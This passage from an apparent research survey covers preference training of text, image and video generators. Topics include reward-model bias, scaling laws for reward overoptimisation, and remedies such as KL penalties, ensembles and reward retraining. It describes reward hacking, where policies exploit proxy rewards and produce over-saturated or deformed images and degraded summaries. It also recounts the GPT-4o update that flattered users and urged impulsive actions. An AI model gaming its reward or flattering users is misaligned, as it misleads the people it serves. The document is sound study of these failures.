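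*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to test for changes in race and gender. With prompts that didn't mention race, optimising for ImageReward or HPS turned more than 80% of images of Black people into images of people whom a classifier labelled white. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These experiments show what the scores reward, but ordinary training may change a generator less.

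*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces labellers' preferences from the labels to video generators. In the comparisons behind HPSv2, labellers tended to prefer pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they tended to prefer pictures of women for 11 of 18, a split that could easily be chance.

The researchers then compared two video generators with their versions from before preference training. On a scale where 0 means equal numbers of men and women and higher values mean more men, the first generator's score rose from 0.48 to 0.53 and the second's from 0.76 to 0.83. When the prompt mentioned only "a person", the share of white people rose from 91% to 93% in the first and fell from 83% to 78% in the second. Preference training made the gender imbalance somewhat worse, but most of it was there before. The second generator shifted towards men even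 though its main reward model slightly favoured women, so a reward model's bias doesn't reliably predict the result.

Some biases are easy to reduce once someone has measured them. Mannering and colleagues subtracted a multiple of estimated attractiveness from each HPSv3 score, which cut the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. But this method requires a measure of attractiveness, which itself comes from people's labels, and it corrects only the bias the researchers looked for.

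Developers can also choose a taste openly. Flux Krea's developers argued that averaging people's preferences produces a compromise that satisfies nobody, so they trained the image generator on their own taste. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it followed unconventional prompts better than the other Flux models, but the real reason may be that it started from a version with less previous preference training.

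### Preferences and values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent values poorly, an objection that better sampling of labellers wouldn't answer. A choice between two answers doesn't record the reasons behind it, such as whether the labeller found one answer unkind or merely dull. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a common scale, in which case no single score can represent them. And a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

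Written constitutions and rubrics move some way in this direction, because they state reasons that people can argue about. But a company that writes its own constitution hasn't negotiated it with anyone. Developers also still often use comparisons to train or test the models that apply such rules.

The pragmatic defence of RLHF is that a score can be wrong in theory and still improve the output. ImageReward agreed with labellers' choices only 65% of the time, yet people preferred the pictures from a generator trained on it with ReFL. Knox and colleagues found that even the less accurate formula led to near-optimal driving when it had enough data. This defence is convincing for ordinary requests, where most people want roughly the same thing.

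Guo and colleagues consider a version of this defence for pictures, which holds that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. They reply that a default shouldn't override an explicit request, and that generators such as Google's Nano Banana can make both conventional and unconventional pictures well. The usual evidence for the defence is a result such as "people preferred the new model 85% of the time". This figure pools judges just as a reward model pools labellers, so it can rise while the output gets much worse for the other 15%.

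## What the versions assume about optimising a learned reward

Training a policy on a reward model's scores also rewards behaviour that the model mistakenly scores too highly. The table shows how the main versions handled this risk. The third column covers only limits on the total distance from the starting policy, not the limits that PPO and its relatives place on the size of each update.

| Case | Starting policy | Limit on drift | New judgements during training | Optimiser |
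|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017: games and robots | Random | None | Throughout | A2C or TRPO |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019: summaries | Pretrained | KL penalty | Throughout | PPO |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020: summaries | Supervised | KL penalty | Between batches | PPO |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022: instructions | Supervised | Weak KL penalty, pretraining text | Few | PPO |
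| DPO, 2023: text | Supervised | KL penalty built into the formula | None | DPO |
| Black and colleagues, 2023: images | Pretrained | None, stopped by eye | None | DDPO |
| Flow-GRPO, 2025: images | Pretrained | KL penalty | None | GRPO |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025: video | Supervised | None | None | Reward gradient |
| Kandinsky 6.0, 2026: video with sound | Supervised | Very weak KL penalty | None | Relative of GRPO |

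In every version, a learned reward replaces human judgement for most of the training, and an algorithm strongly optimises the policy to increase that reward. This is true even of DPO, because the policy's own probabilities imply a reward for every output.

The 2017 team kept collecting comparisons during training to correct the reward. Once policies started from pretrained models, a KL penalty could replace some of this correction, and developers collected labels in batches. Many image and video developers then stopped collecting judgements during training, and some also dropped the penalty. *GRPO-Guard* (2026), a variant of Flow-GRPO, has no KL penalty and instead controls each update more tightly.

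### How much optimisation a reward model can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the basic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the study used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how its gold score changed.

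They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these formulas:

PPO: R = d × (α − β ln d)

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the proxy. For PPO, the best score is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values picked only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

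| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 64 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

A divergence of 4 is enough for about 80% of the possible improvement. Beyond 20 the answers get worse, and at 148 they are no better than before training, even though the proxy's score has kept rising.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α. In the example, lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.09 and moves it to a divergence of 106. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

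Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in the gold score, so quality rises more slowly than the proxy's score but never falls. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers in the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they stop helping.

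Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the number of comparisons limits the gain. In a simplified model where the true scores follow a bell curve with spread σ, they proved that the average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit, however well the reward model is fitted. With p = 1, the logarithm is about 8.7 for 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. This hundredfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by only 24%.

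Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Neither study used human labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one. Their theorem also assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance. Comparisons of a policy's latest outputs, like those used in 2017, could be more useful.

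### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it runs into the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on the Reddit summaries, with models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. The win rate against human summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the PPO formula from 2022 fitted this pattern well. With weak penalties, the summaries were often best after a quarter of the training data.

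DPO is prone to this because comparisons between some answers don't determine how likely other answers should be. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's penalty is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving each of them 50%, or by giving almost all the probability to C, which nobody has judged, and splitting the rest equally between A and B.

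It is also harder to know when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between how accurately a DPO model's implied reward predicted people's choices and how good the model's summaries were. Correcting for length, a well-known weakness of DPO, didn't remove the decline in quality.

### Faults in pictures and video

Over-optimised image generators tend to produce garish colours. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising during training while the pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160. *E-GRPO* (2026) describes similar colours when a Human Preference Score was the only reward. Adding a CLIP score helped, but human faces or figures still appeared when the prompt hadn't asked for them, for example in pictures of a jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod.

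In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained one generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards in turn. HPS led to vivid colours and less accurate objects, while an object detector led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Every reward also produced warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and bodies merged with other things. The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images, one with such a fault and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. Counting ties as half, ImageReward scored the fault-free image higher 68% of the time, HPS 53% and the LAION aesthetics predictor 42%. Guessing would give 50%, so two of these models offered almost no protection against deformed objects.

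Generators can also lose variety. Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, used DDPO to train a generator of faces on the LAION predictor. They made 1,000 faces before training and 1,000 after, and mapped them by their CLIP embeddings. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but the new faces were bunched around the original face with the highest score. *PRDP* (2024) reports a more extreme loss of variety with the same predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input. After long training on 45 animal names, DDPO made similar images for all of them.

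In video, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, a reward for motion can also favour flicker and a shaking camera. They trained a small version of the open generator Wan2.1 on VideoAlign's scores. The model's total VBench score barely changed, from 79.6 to 79.5, but its score for placing objects correctly fell from 68.1 to 62.9.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

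In the 2022 experiments, the gold judge was right by definition, but real approval can be misleading, as happened with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 24 and 25 April made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

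OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the new signal.

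The tests before release looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later called the release the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems like this, even when user trials look good.

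The trial couldn't have caught the problem reliably because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked an answer at the time. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. More judgements of the same kind would probably have confirmed the mistake, as with the copied summaries of 2019.

### Which remedies work

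A remedy can look effective just because it slows training, since a policy that has reached a lower reward has usually had less chance to exploit the reward. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same reward, using 64 images per prompt to measure how far the images have drifted and how varied they are.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 text experiments, a penalty was no better than stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, a penalty did protect image quality, perhaps because a reward for showing the right number of objects leaves out much more than a proxy for overall quality does.

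Penalties also slow training and need tuning. In *GARDO* (2025), a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the generator reached only 72% accuracy on its object task in 400 steps, which the paper considers a serious loss of efficiency. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a penalty setting of 10 worked well for SDXL but ruined images from the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Testing each setting took a separate run of 32 GPU-hours. One answer is to adjust the penalty during training, which *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports led to fewer blank white backgrounds while rewards stayed high.

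Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) think the usual penalty, an average over the policy's own outputs, is unreliable. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, they replace it with an average over a fixed set of data. In practice, they continue ordinary denoising training alongside the reward, much as InstructGPT's training continued to include pretraining text. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), the tests took over a million GPU-hours and included 10,000 human evaluations. People preferred this method's results in blind votes, which is much better evidence than a rise in another automatic score, though the team tested its own method.

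The evidence for ensembles is weaker. The 2017 team averaged three reward models, and a more cautious version lowers the score when the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same comparisons can easily share a mistake and so agree on a wrong score.

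*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* combined an object detector with a model of human taste, but the unrealistic colours and deformed bodies remained. Although the two rewards have different weaknesses, neither penalised these faults. Adding a reward aimed at the faults worked better, though this requires someone to notice them first. The paper used only about 200 example images to tune the instructions of a vision-language model, which then chose the image without them in 80% of the paper's pairs. When this reward was used alongside HPS, the generator's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while its beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

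The weight given to each reward also matters. Li and colleagues reduce the weight of any reward that no longer separates videos made from the same prompt. Even with a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge, ordinary training raised Wan2.1's VBench total only from 79.6 to 79.7, while adjusting the weights during training raised it to 80.6.

Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs has the longest record. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, scores collapsed under a frozen reward model but recovered when labelling continued. The 2022 formula suggests why. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round of training to d = 8 gives a gold score of 1.35. Two rounds of d = 4, with a new reward model in between, give 1.78 each, or 3.56 in total. This calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the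 rounds became too short. Retraining also requires new labels for every round, which is probably why so few image and video developers do it.

Matching the reward model to the generator from the start takes fewer resources. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for single attributes, such as an oil-painting style. The generator makes pairs of pictures from the same noise, one with the attribute in the prompt and one without. The reward model then learns mainly from labelled real pictures that resemble these. Its training also includes real pictures with similar content but without the attribute, so that it doesn't reward subjects typical of the style instead of the style itself.

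Weng's team also limits the reward itself, so that increases in score count for less and less above the level that real examples typically reach. GRPO would normally undo this by dividing by the spread within each group, so they use a fixed scale instead. They report a better balance between style and quality than with unlimited maximisation. But the matching uses pictures the generator made before training, so, unlike new judgements, it becomes less accurate as the generator changes.

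### Garish pictures and pleasing answers

Over-saturated pictures and flattering answers have the same basic cause. The reward measures only part of what people want, and training improves that part but makes the rest worse. Visual failures may be less dangerous because anyone can see them. Black and colleagues could choose a good version of their generator by looking at its pictures, whereas GPT-4o's flattery passed a trial with real users.

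But some over-optimised text is also obviously bad, and some visual faults are easy to miss. No one would mistake the insulting summary of the would-be gymnast's post from 2020 for a good one. Yet nobody can tell from one portrait that a generator now makes nearly the same face every time, and people who rank images by quality may not realise that they are favouring attractive faces. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares visual reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which small changes to an input greatly raise a classifier's score. Similar changes to an image could raise its reward without a viewer noticing.

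It is probably better to distinguish faults that are visible in a single output from hidden faults, which people can find only with other information, such as the source of a summary, many more pictures from the same generator, or what happened to the user a month later. Text seems to have more hidden faults, because a false sentence can read as well as a true one. Collecting new human comparisons can correct the visible faults, but it may reinforce the hidden ones.

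None of these studies measured how often people notice each kind of fault. Researchers could take text and image policies from several points along an over-optimisation curve and ask new labellers to compare each policy's outputs with those of the starting policy. Half the labellers would see only single outputs, and the other half would also get the sources or a large sample of outputs. If the extra information changed verdicts on text much more than verdicts on images, over-optimised text would be harder to detect.
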